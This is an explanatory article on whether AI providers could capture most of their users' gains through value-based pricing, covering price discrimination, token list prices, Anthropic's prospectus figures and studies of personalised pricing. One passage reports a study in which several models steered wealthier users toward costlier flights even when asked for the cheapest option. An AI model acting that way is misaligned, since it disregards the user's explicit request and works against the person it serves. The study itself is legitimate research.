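# Could AI providers capture most of their users' gains through value-based pricing?

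## What value-based pricing is and how AI is sold today

Value-based pricing means setting a price by what a product is worth to the buyer rather than what it costs to supply. Airlines, drug companies and makers of business software have done this for decades. AI providers have an unusual reason to want it, because the same language model may use about as much computing to draft one customer's routine memo as to find the fault that has stopped another customer's production line. A provider that charged for each job by its value to the customer could keep most of the gain that would otherwise go to users.

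In late 2026, the large AI providers' published prices are mostly per month, per employee or per amount of text processed, rather than based on what the customer gains. Providers may price this way because of competition, because they plan to grow first and charge more later, or because they don't know what customers' tasks are worth. Each explanation implies a quite different future for AI pricing.

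### Willingness to pay, surplus and capture share

A user's willingness to pay for a task is the most they would pay to have it done, given their alternatives. Suppose a contract review is worth $60 to a small firm. If a rival model does an equally good review for $5, the firm will not pay any other provider more than $5. User surplus is what the task is worth to the user minus the price paid, so at $5 the firm's surplus is $55.

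Variable cost is what the provider spends to serve one more task, mainly on chip time and electricity. It excludes the cost of training the model, because the provider has already spent that money.

Capture share combines these quantities:

capture share = (revenue − variable cost of the tasks served) ÷ (total value of all worthwhile tasks − variable cost of serving all of them)

A task is worthwhile if it is worth more to the user than it costs to serve. At a capture share of zero, the provider sells at cost and users keep the whole gain, while at 100% they keep none of it. A high share doesn't necessarily make the provider rich, because it still has to pay for training and salaries out of what it captures.

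Price discrimination means charging different prices to different buyers, or for different uses, for reasons other than cost. Economists use the term neutrally and, since Arthur Pigou's work of 1920, have divided the practice into three degrees. Under first-degree, or perfect, discrimination, the seller charges the most the buyer is willing to pay for each use, such as $60 for the contract review and $500 for the fault diagnosis, even though the model and computing cost are the same. Under second-degree discrimination, everyone sees the same menu and buyers sort themselves. AI subscriptions that offer bigger allowances at higher prices can work this way, because choosing the $200 plan reveals something about a buyer's willingness to pay. Under third-degree discrimination, the seller sets prices by group, using a trait it can observe. Academic discounts are a familiar example, and Anthropic's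 *Pricing* mentions one as a possibility for users of its Claude models.

### What a seller needs in order to discriminate

A seller can do any of this only if it has some market power, it can tell buyers or uses apart, and its customers can't easily resell to each other.

Market power here means being able to charge more than cost without losing the customer. If several rivals would write the same memo for $1, nobody will pay $3 for it, however useful it is. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, describes professionals as seemingly quick to switch to cheaper models as long as performance holds up. If that is right, no provider has much power over them. But this is a reporter's impression, and a company that has built one model into its internal systems may be much slower to switch than a programmer choosing a tool for the afternoon.

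An AI provider has a harder time telling uses apart than an airline, which does well enough by guessing who is travelling on business. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), a Toulouse School of Economics article about research by the economist Alex Smolin and two co-authors, explains that value varies within a single user's requests as well as between users, since some requests are trivial and others save hours. Even if a provider knows that a customer is a law firm, it cannot tell from that alone whether the next request concerns a birthday message or a merger agreement.

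Resale can undermine charging different customers different prices. Suppose a provider charged students $3 for a contract review and law firms $60. Somebody would soon open a student account and sell reviews to law firms. Access to the model is easy to resell, even though a finished review of one company's lease is of little use to anyone else. Some firms already make a business of reselling access. TSE cites Quora's Poe and GitHub Copilot, whose subscribers get a monthly budget to spend across models from several developers. Cloud companies sell access too, and Anthropic notes that Google sets its own prices for the Claude models it manages on its cloud. Developers have agreed to all of these arrangements and can refuse new ones. But a developer that sells through another company may also know less about who is using the model and for what.

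### How providers charge in late 2026

Individuals mostly buy a flat monthly subscription. CostBench, a site that tracks software prices, listed Claude plans in November 2026 at $20 a month for Pro, $100 for Max and $200 for Ultra. According to AI Toolbox's *Claude Pricing*, Max allows five times as much use as Pro, and Ultra allows ten times Pro's weekly amount. Every paid plan from Pro upward includes Anthropic's most capable public model for technical work, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A Pro subscriber therefore pays the same $20 for a month of idle questions as for a month that includes one very valuable answer, provided both stay within the usage limits.

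Companies buy AI by the seat, meaning one subscription per employee. CostBench lists Claude's Team plan at $25 or $125 per seat per month. For larger organisations, AI Toolbox reports a price from $20 per seat plus usage, so the seat price is something like an entrance fee. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sells its Business plan per user per month. It publishes no price for its Enterprise plan and sends buyers to its sales staff.

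Software developers, and firms building their own products on a language model, pay by the token, a fragment of text that providers use to measure usage. They pay one rate for input, the text they send, and a higher rate for output, the text the model generates. Big buyers can often get lower rates than the public ones. One way is committed spend, a contract in which the buyer promises to spend a minimum amount over a period in return for better terms. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case, and OpenAI refers enterprise customers to their own agreements for their rates and discounts. Some sellers use outcome-based pricing and charge only when they deliver a defined result, such as a resolved support case.

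An investigator looking for value-based pricing should start with negotiated contracts. A salesperson who has spent weeks learning about a customer's business can quote a price based on that knowledge, and nobody outside the deal will see it. But a discount may equally reflect the lower cost of serving a large, steady customer. An investigator would need the contracts and the provider's cost data to tell how much each contributed.

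### The list price of a token

The public prices are easier to inspect, and the table gives them for three models in US dollars per million tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are frontier models, meaning they are among the most capable on sale. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, describes Astra as aimed at demanding professional work and Sol as built for everyday use. "Cached input" is text the provider has already processed and stored, "batch" is work the customer is willing to wait for, and "fast" is the same model at higher speed.

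| Model | Input | Output | Cached input | Batch, input / output | Fast, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 | $4 / $20 | $16 / $80 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $0.40 | $4 / $20 | $16 / $80 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | $1 / $5 | $4 / $20 |

The Claude figures come from Anthropic and the GPT figures from OpenAI's *Flagship models*. The two frontier models' standard input and output prices match to the dollar, after both companies cut their prices by a fifth in November. The same text may still cost different amounts to process, because different models can split it into different numbers of tokens. Anthropic says its newer models split the same text into roughly 30 percent more tokens than its older ones.

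The rate changes with speed, delay, storage and location, but not with what the task is worth. OpenAI sets out the full calculation for enterprise customers who pay by the token: the bill is the number of tokens of each kind times the rate for that kind, plus any charges for extra features, regardless of what the customer does with the answer.

In a worked example from Anthropic, an hour-long coding session uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. On Claude Opus 5.5, the tokens cost 50 cents and the running time adds 8 cents. The same tokens would cost $1.00 at the standard rates for Fable 5.2 or Astra, and 25 cents on Sol. On each model, the price is the same whether the session tidies up a hobby project or repairs a payment system that has been losing a retailer thousands of dollars an hour.

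The total bill varies a great deal from task to task, but it depends on the computing used rather than the value of the result. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, asked several OpenAI models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The cheapest drawing in his published comparison, from Sol at "high" effort, cost 2.41 cents, and the most expensive, from Astra at "max", cost 88.71 cents. The Astra drawing was better, but not 37 times as valuable. A higher bill can even come with a worse result. On a test of real coding tasks, Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at high effort and $44.70 at maximum effort, where it scored lower than it had at a cheaper setting. Harder tasks tend to use more tokens and are probably worth more on average, so charging by the token happens to reflect some of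 the difference in value, but only roughly.

Some items on the lists come closer to pricing by use. OpenAI says Ultrafast, an even faster service for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, costs three times the standard rate through February 2027 and six times from March. Because the price doubles on a fixed date, the increase looks more like the end of an introductory offer than a change in cost. Customers in a great hurry are also likely to have a lot at stake.

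OpenAI also sells versions of its models for particular professions. It charges the general Astra rate for the legal configuration, though lawyers might well pay more. That may not last, because OpenAI's enterprise rate card lists the price of the earlier GPT-6 legal configuration as promotional, available at least through 31 December 2026. OpenAI does charge more for GPT-6 Cyber, which costs $20 for input and $100 for output, twice the rate for GPT-6 Astra, the general model of the same generation. Anthropic, by contrast, charges vetted security and life-science users the Fable price for Mythos 5.2, which Franzen describes as the same underlying model as Fable with different safeguards. The price alone isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI's premium reflects what security teams will pay, the expense of vetting them, or a costlier model.

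TSE interprets the flat developer rates, a simple price per token, as the strategy of a firm that wants to maximise total value, which would mean that providers are putting adoption ahead of short-term profit. The article says developers get no volume discounts, which is true of public list prices but overlooks the negotiated deals. A simpler explanation for the flat rates may be that competition keeps providers from charging more. Flat prices also aren't necessarily low, since a provider with no rivals could charge the same amount for every task and still take a large part of users' gains.

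### A market of 111 tasks

Imagine a small market with one provider. Each month its users have 100 memos worth $3 each, 10 contract reviews worth $60 each and 1 fault diagnosis worth $500. Each task costs the provider $1 to serve. Together the tasks are worth $1,400 and cost $111, so the available surplus is $1,289. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume users have no other way to get the work done, so their willingness to pay equals the full worth of each task.

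Suppose first that the provider must charge one price for everything. Only three prices are worth considering, because at any price in between, the provider could charge a little more without losing any tasks.

| Price | Tasks served | Provider earns | Users keep | Lost | Capture share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 for every task | 111 | $222 | $1,067 | $0 | 17% |
| $60 for every task | 11 | $649 | $440 | $200 | 50% |
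| $500 for every task | 1 | $499 | $0 | $790 | 39% |
| Each task at its full worth | 111 | $1,289 | $0 | $0 | 100% |

The provider chooses $60. It sells eleven tasks for $660, spends $11 on serving them and earns $649, half of the available surplus. The user with the broken machine pays $60 for something worth $500 and keeps the other $440. The contract users pay what their reviews are worth and gain nothing. Nobody buys a memo, although each would have been worth $2 more than it cost to make, so $200 of potential value is lost.

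If the provider can see what each task is worth and charges accordingly, as in the last row, it serves every task, including the memos, and earns the whole $1,289. Of the $640 increase, $200 is new value from memos that previously went unwritten, and $440 previously stayed with the user who needed the diagnosis.

Perfect discrimination is an improvement if only total value counts, because it raises the surplus from $1,089 to $1,289, but it cuts the users' share from $440 to nothing. Selling every task at its $1 cost would also get all 111 done, with the entire $1,289 going to users, so the $200 gain from discrimination only reverses a loss that the monopolist's single price caused. That gain also depends on the memos, which go unserved at the single price. Without them in the market, the single price would still be $60, every task would be done, and discrimination would only move $440 from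 users to the provider.

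## How to measure the share of value a provider takes

In the market of 111 tasks, we could easily calculate the capture share because we knew what every task was worth. A real provider's accounts show what it earned but not what its customers gained, and estimating that gain is most of the difficulty.

### From a list of tasks to a share

The analyst starts by listing the tasks people use the model for and the tasks they would use it for at a lower price. A survey of actual use at $60 per task would include the ten contract reviews and the fault diagnosis but omit the 100 memos. The analyst would then calculate the provider's share as 60% instead of 50%.

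Each task then needs a value, measured against what the user would otherwise have done. If a consultant would have found the fault for $200, AI is worth $200 to that user, not $500. The available surplus falls from $1,289 to $989, and the provider's share rises to 66% on the same $649 of earnings.

The right comparison for measuring users' gains from AI is their best option without it. A rival model that reviews contracts for $5 limits what any one provider can charge, but it doesn't reduce what users gain from having AI. Using the rival as the comparison would measure one provider's advantage over another, which is usually much smaller.

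With these values, the analyst can apply the capture-share formula, which subtracts serving costs from both the total value and the provider's revenue. Those costs should include the cost of serving free users, since their tasks count towards the total value.

There is a shortcut if high prices aren't putting many people off. Let *m* be the fraction of revenue left after serving costs, and *u* the user surplus per dollar of revenue. Then

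capture share = *m* ÷ (*m* + *u*)

In the example at $60, *m* is 0.98 and *u* is 0.67, so the shortcut gives 60%, the same as the survey that left out the memos. The shortcut leaves them out too, so its result is an upper limit on the provider's share.

### Three ways to estimate value

One way is a choice experiment, which offers people money to give something up and records who accepts. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, asked Americans whether they would give up generative AI for a month in return for a payment, and varied the amount. The average value came to about $98 a month. Across some 82 million adult users, that is roughly $97 billion for 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google took in about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year.

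On these figures, *u* is about 14. The providers' share would have been at most 7% even if serving had cost nothing, and about 3% with a margin of 40%. So for consumers in 2024, the providers' share was small whatever their margin.

The share depends heavily on the $98 estimate. People usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, which raises the estimate. If nobody in the experiment really loses access, participants can also name a large sum without consequence. But the estimate leaves out most of what employers gain. Even if the true consumer surplus were only a quarter as large as estimated, the provider's share would still be below a quarter.

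Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a later estimate of consumers' gains, $172 billion a year by early 2026. Provider revenue has grown much faster than that estimate, but much of the growth came from businesses, whose gains the estimate doesn't cover. Dividing revenue by the estimate would therefore make the providers' share appear to have risen sharply.

For business use, analysts more often measure savings. They time a task with and without AI, then multiply the hours saved by the wage. The usual error is to count savings that never turn into money. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile from an investor-research site, mentions an underwriting process at the accounting firm PwC that went from 10 weeks to 10 days. The elapsed time fell by 86%, but the file may have spent most of those 10 weeks waiting. Wage costs may have barely fallen, or the faster answer may have won business worth far more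 than the wages. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, which found that companies often hadn't gotten the value they expected from AI.

The third method is to estimate a demand curve, which shows how much people buy at each price. The area under the curve and above the price is the user surplus. This method has the big advantage of using real purchases, but it works badly when the product keeps changing. Anthropic tends to cut prices when it releases new models, so an analyst can't easily tell whether customers bought more because the model was cheaper or because it was better. The curve is also least reliable at very high prices, where it matters most, because nobody has ever had to pay $500 for a prompt and the data contain little about the users who would.

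Some researchers instead estimate how much buyers could save by switching to open-weight models, which any firm with the hardware can download and run. These estimates measure a difference in price rather than the value of the work.

### What innovators have kept in the past

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004), the standard long-run reference, estimates that about 2.2% of the gain from new technology in US businesses outside farming showed up as profits above a normal return on capital between 1948 and 2001. Nordhaus estimates that innovators kept around 7% of the gains at first, and that this share shrank by about a fifth each year as competitors caught up. At that rate, it drops below 1% within ten years.

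Nordhaus's 2.2% figure is a good reason to doubt that AI providers will keep most of the gains by default, but it doesn't prove that they can't. It is an average over the whole economy, including innovators whose products anyone could copy as well as those with strong patents. Nordhaus also subtracted a normal return on capital. The capture share includes that return, so it would be higher for the same company.

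### Working from prices and quantities alone

All of these methods need some estimate of what users would have paid. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) gives a method that doesn't, but it answers the narrower question of whether users gained or lost when a seller moved from one price to several. It needs only the price and quantity before the change, and the price and quantity in each group of customers afterwards.

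The method assumes that the seller chose its prices to make as much money as possible. In the paper's first example, scaled up to rounder numbers, a monopolist sells 1,000 units at $10. It then splits its customers into two groups and sells 700 units at $8 to one and 400 at $12 to the other.

The $12 group brings in $4,800. If more than 480 people in that group had been willing to buy at $10, the seller would have earned more by charging them $10. So at most 480 of the original 1,000 sales were to people whose price went up, and at least 520 were to people who now pay $2 less. Buyers save at least $1,040 on those sales alone.

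The same reasoning limits the losses. At any price *p* between $10 and $12, the high-price group can't have wanted more than 4,800 ÷ *p* units. Adding up the losses over that range gives

4,800 × ln(12 ÷ 10) ≈ $875

so users as a whole gained at least $165, whatever the demand curve looked like.

If the higher price is $24 instead and everything else stays the same, the 400 sales in that group cost buyers $14 more each than before, a loss of at least $5,600. The gains in the $8 group can't exceed 5,600 × ln(10 ÷ 8), or about $1,250, so users lose at least $4,350 overall. The seller's total sales rise from 1,000 to 1,100 in both cases, so you can't distinguish them by sales volume alone.

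With other numbers, the result can be a range that includes zero, in which case the data don't determine its sign. The method also includes two tests. First, under the smallest demand consistent with the sales figures, the old price must have been at least as profitable as charging everybody one of the new prices. Second, the split must not have reduced total revenue. If the data fail either test, something other than price discrimination is going on.

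The method is poorly suited to AI because it assumes a monopolist selling one product, constant costs, and demand that doesn't change between the two periods. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in a single quarter while its models, prices and costs all changed, so a comparison over a year would be close to meaningless.

The method could work for one model over a few weeks. Suppose OpenAI raised the price of its legal configuration and cut the general rate at the same time. An agency with the sales figures for both could calculate the bounds in an afternoon, although competition would still make them approximate. Thereze and Vaidya suggest that regulators could use this kind of screening. It would show whether users were better or worse off than before, but not what share of the value the provider was taking.

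### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

The other half of the calculation is the provider's own earnings. Outsiders had to guess at these until 26 October, when Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. The table combines figures from the filings, as reported by Sacra and by Strauss and O'Reilly in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026). The first-quarter compute figure is the nine-month total minus the second and third quarters.

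| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | 72% | −$1.7bn |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | 48% | +$1.0bn |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | 58% | −$0.6bn |

The net loss of $104 billion for the nine months is irrelevant here because most of it is an accounting charge caused by a rise in Anthropic's valuation.

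Anthropic attributes its third-quarter loss mainly to renting $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It also took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Excluding that charge and stock-based pay, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19% the quarter before.

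None of these is the 85% margin that Palazzolo reported in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* and that has been widely repeated since. The table shows that it cannot be Anthropic's margin after all compute costs in any of the three quarters. If compute had been Anthropic's only expense, its margin would have been 28%, 52% and 42%. An 85% margin would have limited third-quarter costs to 15% of revenue, or $2.5 billion, which is about a quarter of the compute bill.

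So the 85% must leave out most of Anthropic's computing costs. It most likely measures the margin on running models for paying customers, excluding training and research. That is close to the *m* in the formula, but before using it, an analyst would need to know whether it also excludes free users and the cloud companies' cut. The prospectus doesn't give enough detail to recalculate the figure. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic disclosed neither how many tokens it processed nor its revenue or cost per token, and they want regulators to require both.

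The cloud companies' cut could be large. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Anthropic, First Read* that Anthropic counts those sales gross, before the marketplace takes its share. Gross revenue correctly measures what users pay, but some of that money goes to Amazon or Google, so Anthropic captures a smaller share of the value than the whole chain does.

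Price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3% of what the third quarter would otherwise have brought in, according to figures from the filing in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be the reason. A company that could charge customers the full value of their tasks wouldn't need to lower its prices in response, although a seller with real market power may also cut prices to bring in new uses.

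Other evidence on competition is mixed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that customers can leave at any time while Anthropic's computing bills are fixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks growth slowed partly because rival models had become relatively better, which is what one would expect if customers do leave. But existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. They could have become dependent on Claude or could just be giving it much more work, and total spending doesn't show which.

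The prospectus also mentions that knowledge workers generate more than $40 trillion of economic value a year. Lorica (2026) rightly objects in *Anthropic's IPO* that this is not the revenue available to model providers. The figure is also the wrong denominator for calculating the share of value that a provider captures, because it includes all the value of knowledge work, most of which people would produce without AI.

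### Why a high margin is not a high share

A margin compares the provider's earnings with its revenue. A capture share compares them with what the work was worth. In the market of 111 tasks, the two have little to do with each other:

| Price per task | Margin | Capture share |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 67% | 17% |
| $6.67 | 85% | 5% |
| $60 | 98% | 50% |
| $500 | 99.8% | 39% |

At a price of $6.67, the provider has the 85% margin reported for Anthropic but captures 5% of the surplus. That price is too high for the memo users, and it is a small fraction of what the other users' tasks are worth. Raising the price from $60 to $500 increases the provider's margin but reduces its share of the surplus.

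If Anthropic's 85% is the margin on serving customers, the formula implies that the company captures half the gains only if its customers gain 85 cents, after paying, for each dollar they spend. If they gain $5 instead, Anthropic's share is about 15%. Nobody has published a good estimate of that gain for business customers, so Anthropic's share can't be calculated from the prospectus alone.

The same example shows why the capture share leaves out training costs. If training the model cost $800 a month, the provider would still capture half of the available surplus at $60 per task, but it would lose $151 a month. Deducting training as a serving cost would make the provider appear to capture nothing and its users look much better off than they are, even though the user with the broken machine would still pay $60.

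OpenAI's losses are weak evidence of how much value its users keep. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Earlier in the year, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, OpenAI was losing about $1.22 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic made about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, on its own adjusted measure. This difference doesn't show that OpenAI leaves its users more of the value, because the two companies now charge the same token prices for their top models. The difference could come from research spending, the number of free users, or how each company adjusts its figures.

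A provider that doesn't earn back its training costs will eventually have to raise prices, find cheaper ways to train, or stop. The analyst should therefore calculate the share of value the provider captures in a given period, and separately check whether a model's lifetime earnings cover its training costs.

Computing costs are an awkward case because Anthropic usually contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the short run, an extra task costs it almost nothing until its chips are busy, and then costs whatever emergency capacity costs. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) makes the related point that the real cost of a token depends on how fully the provider uses its hardware. The capture share is best calculated using the average cost of chip time over the length of the contracts, because otherwise it would fluctuate with how busy the data centres were.

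### Signs that the share is rising

An analyst who can't measure the capture share directly can still track whether it is going up.

The most direct sign is the price of a completed task compared with its value. *OpenAI's CFO* (Estrada, 2026) describes a proposal by Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, to divide the full cost of the work by the number of tasks that met a set standard. This is better than the price per token, which doesn't reflect that a model needing three attempts costs three times as much to use. Measuring the provider's share also requires separating what the buyer pays the provider from what it spends on staff to check the results.

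A higher price doesn't necessarily mean that the provider takes a larger share of the value. Suppose the price of a contract review rises from $5 to $8, but the new version also catches errors that used to cost the firm money, so the review's value rises from $60 to $150. The price has gone up by 60%, while the provider's share of the value has fallen from about 8% to 5%. Evans (2026) observes that companies are willing to pay hundreds of thousands of dollars per programmer for AI coding, but this doesn't show that providers take a large share unless the extra software is worth only slightly more than that.

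Another sign is a growing spread between what different customers pay for the same service. The comparison has to be between customers with the same model, speed, volume and contract length, since all of these affect cost. If insurers still pay more than retailers, and the gap depends on how much each stands to gain, the provider is probably pricing by value. Anthropic has about 250 customers that each pay it more than $10 million a year and over 1,900 that pay more than $1 million, so an authority with access to the contracts would have plenty to compare. It would need to allow for some buyers being better at negotiating.

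The last sign is whether prices fall when costs do. Under strong competition, most of the saving should reach customers. If the cost of a task in the example dropped from $1 to 50 cents and the price stayed at $3, the provider's margin would rise from 67% to 83% and its share from 17% to 21%. One such quarter would be weak evidence, since the provider might only be making up for earlier prices that were too low, but several in a row would be stronger evidence.

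Anthropic's margins fell in the third quarter because of expensive short-term computing, which it expects to replace with cheaper capacity as its own dedicated infrastructure comes online. If its token prices then fall roughly in line with its costs, competition is still holding down the share of value it takes. If its prices for models of the same quality don't fall and its customers stay, that share is rising.

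## Whether a provider can tell what a task is worth

To charge $3 for a memo and $500 for a fault diagnosis, a provider has to tell the two apart before it quotes a price. It has plenty of information for this. The prompt describes the task, and attached files often make the stakes obvious, as with a log from a stopped production line or a merger agreement with the price filled in. The account type distinguishes a student from a law firm. A connected email inbox may contain payslips or a human expert's quote for the same work. Paying double for the fast service suggests urgency. Past use shows how much customers buy and whether they bought less the last time prices rose.

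A provider might use these clues to infer how rich the user is, what the task is worth, or how much the user would pay given the alternatives. Only the last gives it a profitable price. Suppose a wealthy executive wants a birthday message and a nearly bankrupt factory wants a fault found. A provider that priced by wealth would charge the executive more, even though the factory's task is worth more. A provider that priced by task value would charge the factory more, but its price might still be far too high if a rival model would find the fault for much less.

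A customer's alternatives are also the hardest part for a provider to assess. The provider can look up its rivals' list prices, but it usually doesn't know whether the customer has tried a rival's model on this kind of work, or how much trouble switching would be.

For consumers, the gap between the two quantities seems large. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) use card records covering 174 million consumers and find that people care much less about which provider they have than about having AI at all. The major providers keep only 20% to 45% of their paying customers from one year to the next. So a provider could correctly estimate that a subscriber gets $100 a month of value from AI and still lose that subscriber by charging $40.

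### Inferring wealth

Models can detect a user's wealth without being asked. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to the profiles and inboxes of invented users, along with neutral requests such as finding a flight for a meeting in Chicago. Every user had the same 200 flights available at the same prices. Across 325,000 trials, which also covered health insurance and graduate programmes, eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The price gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance, compared with $92 and $122 for GPT-5.5.

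The models only changed which options they recommended. The prices were fixed, so this was steering rather than pricing by an AI provider. Some of the steering may have been good advice, because people with more money may well prefer a better seat. It is harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, although the gap shrank to about $20 for GPT-5 and Opus 4.8.

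The models didn't need a profile with an income field either. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, it opened the two financial ones in 97% of trials, and the flight gap was $175. The gap was $91 when the model had the whole inbox, perhaps because the other emails diluted the signal.

An AI provider could therefore probably find out which users are rich. But wealth only roughly predicts what a user will pay for a particular task, and most of the tasks that a rich company sends to a model are routine work, such as writing memos.

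### Estimating willingness to pay from a conversation

In a test closer to what a seller needs, Alavi and Nozari (2026, *When Agents Shop for You*) simulated 720 conversations in which one AI agent shopped for wireless headphones from another. Each buyer had a maximum price between $50 and $500. In half of the conversations, the buyer's agent received only a description of a person, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or an audiophile with an expensive home system. In the other half, it was told the maximum price and instructed to keep it secret. A separate agent then read the transcript and estimated the buyer's maximum price.

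| Buyer's maximum | Average estimate, agent given a description | Average estimate, agent given a secret budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

When the agent had a description of the buyer, the estimate rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar of the buyer's maximum. With a secret budget, it rose by only $0.21. The agents with descriptions revealed what their buyers would pay by how they shopped. The student's agent hesitated over a $40 difference between two models, while the audiophile's asked about technical specifications and didn't object to a $400 price.

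Although the slope is one, every average estimate in the middle column is above the buyer's maximum, so a seller who charged those prices would have sold nothing. Overestimating also costs the provider much more than underestimating. If it asks $510 for the fault diagnosis, it loses the whole sale, but if it asks $450, it gives up only $50.

A seller who knew about the bias could correct for it. Suppose there is one buyer at each level, and the seller charges three-quarters of the average estimate. It loses the $50 buyer but sells to the other five for about $1,060, out of the $1,300 that all six would have paid. The best single price would bring in $600. A real seller would probably earn less than $1,060, because it couldn't choose the discount with hindsight and individual estimates would vary around the average. Still, the example suggests that an inaccurate estimate could be worth a lot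 to a seller without close rivals.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the buyers were simulated. The same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played every part, and the researchers wrote each buyer's description and chose the "true" maximum that went with it. The experiment therefore shows that one copy of a model can recognise how another copy portrays a certain kind of shopper. Real shoppers may not match that portrayal, since graduate students sometimes spend $300 on headphones. Even within the simulation, three different descriptions of a $300 buyer led to average estimates of $290, $386 and $480.

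The estimates also depended on the prices mentioned in the conversation. When Alavi and Nozari removed the dollar amounts, the model still ranked the six described buyers correctly, but its estimate of the audiophile's maximum averaged $1,390. A prompt about a broken machine usually doesn't mention what anything costs, so a provider might be able to tell that the diagnosis is worth more than a memo without knowing whether to charge $50 or $500.

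Cost isn't much of an obstacle to estimating what a task is worth. At list prices, GPT-6.2 Sol can read a 50,000-token request for 10 cents. The provider lacks data on how people respond when they see a price, but it can get that by experimenting.

### Personalised prices for real businesses

Dubé and Misra designed such an experiment for ZipRecruiter, a website where companies advertise jobs, and analysed the results in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023). ZipRecruiter ran the experiment in 2015, when it was charging small businesses $99 a month. It showed each of 7,867 prospective customers one of ten prices at random, from $19 to $399, and recorded who subscribed. The researchers then used what each business had entered when registering, such as its state, the kind of job and the benefits on offer, to estimate how it would respond to other prices.

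| Pricing | Predicted revenue per prospective customer |
|---|---|
| The existing $99 | $25.09 |
| The best single price, $327 | $39.01 |
| A different price for each business | $46.57 |

An extra subscriber cost the site almost nothing, so revenue was nearly the same as profit. Personalised prices raised predicted profit by 19% over the best single price, $327, and reduced customers' total surplus by 25%. More than 60% of the businesses would have paid less than $327, but the rest, typically larger firms offering full-time jobs with good benefits, would have lost more than the others gained.

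About two-thirds of the predicted increase over the original revenue came from discovering that $99 was too low. AI buyers should probably worry about flat-rate increases at least as much as personalised prices, because a provider can raise a flat rate without learning anything about individual customers.

ZipRecruiter then charged the personalised prices, capped at $499, to a new group of businesses. It took in $41.59 per prospective customer, compared with $37.79 from a group that saw a flat price of $249. The difference is close to the prediction but not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.069). The cap also made the predicted harm to customers much smaller. Their predicted surplus was only 2% below its level at the best single price, while predicted profit was 8% higher.

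Even without the cap, pricing based on the registration data would have earned ZipRecruiter only 30% of the profit available to a seller who knew exactly what each business would pay. An AI provider sees much more than a registration form, but its pricing problem is harder. ZipRecruiter needed one monthly price per business, whereas the value of AI tasks varies from one request to the next. The study also treats ZipRecruiter as a monopolist, and the company's managers expected no response from rival sites. An AI provider that quoted some customers several times the usual price would make it easy for competitors to win them over.

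### Better information can help or hurt users

ZipRecruiter's customers as a whole lost out, but better information doesn't always have that effect. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) proved in *The Limits of Price Discrimination* that the effect depends on how the information divides buyers into groups.

Three limits always apply. The seller earns at least as much as it would from its best single price, because it can ignore what it knows about buyers and charge that price. Buyers' surplus can't fall below zero, because nobody has to buy. And the two sides together can't get more than the total surplus. The theorem shows that for every outcome within those limits, some way of grouping the buyers produces it, even though the seller charges each group the most profitable price. *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (Kuwahara, 2026) corrects a side claim about using one fixed price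 per group, but this doesn't change the range of outcomes.

In the market of 111 tasks, the provider earns $649 from its best single price, out of a surplus of $1,289. Better information could therefore leave users with anywhere from $0 to $640. The table shows the results for different kinds of information.

| What the provider can recognise | Prices | Provider earns | Users keep | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
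| Nothing | $60 for everything | $649 | $440 | $200 |
| Only the fault diagnosis | $500 for the diagnosis, $60 for the rest | $1,089 | $0 | $200 |
| Simple-looking tasks: the memos and two short contract reviews | $3 for those, $60 for the rest | $735 | $554 | $0 |
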